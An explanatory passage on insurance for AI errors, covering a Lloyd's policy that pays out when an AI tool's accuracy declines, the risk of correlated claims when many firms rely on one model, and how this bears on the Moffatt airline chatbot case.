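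Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by the start-up Armilla. It covers a company's legal costs and damages if a customer sues over an AI tool that performed worse than expected. The insurer first assesses how well the tool works, and a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% could lead to a payment. Such a policy might not cover a chatbot that gave the same wrong answer from the start, since its performance would not have fallen.

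Insurers worry most about many clients making the same mistake at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million. If the errors are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the companies use one model and a single flaw would affect them all, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. An insurer can limit that risk by capping what it pays for any one model's failures, but then its clients have the least protection when a shared model fails.

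Insurance would have made no difference to Moffatt's case, because a claim for C$812 is smaller than the deductible on most business policies. It would matter if 2,000 passengers brought the claim together, and the insurer would then want to know whether anyone at the airline had ever checked the chatbot's answers.
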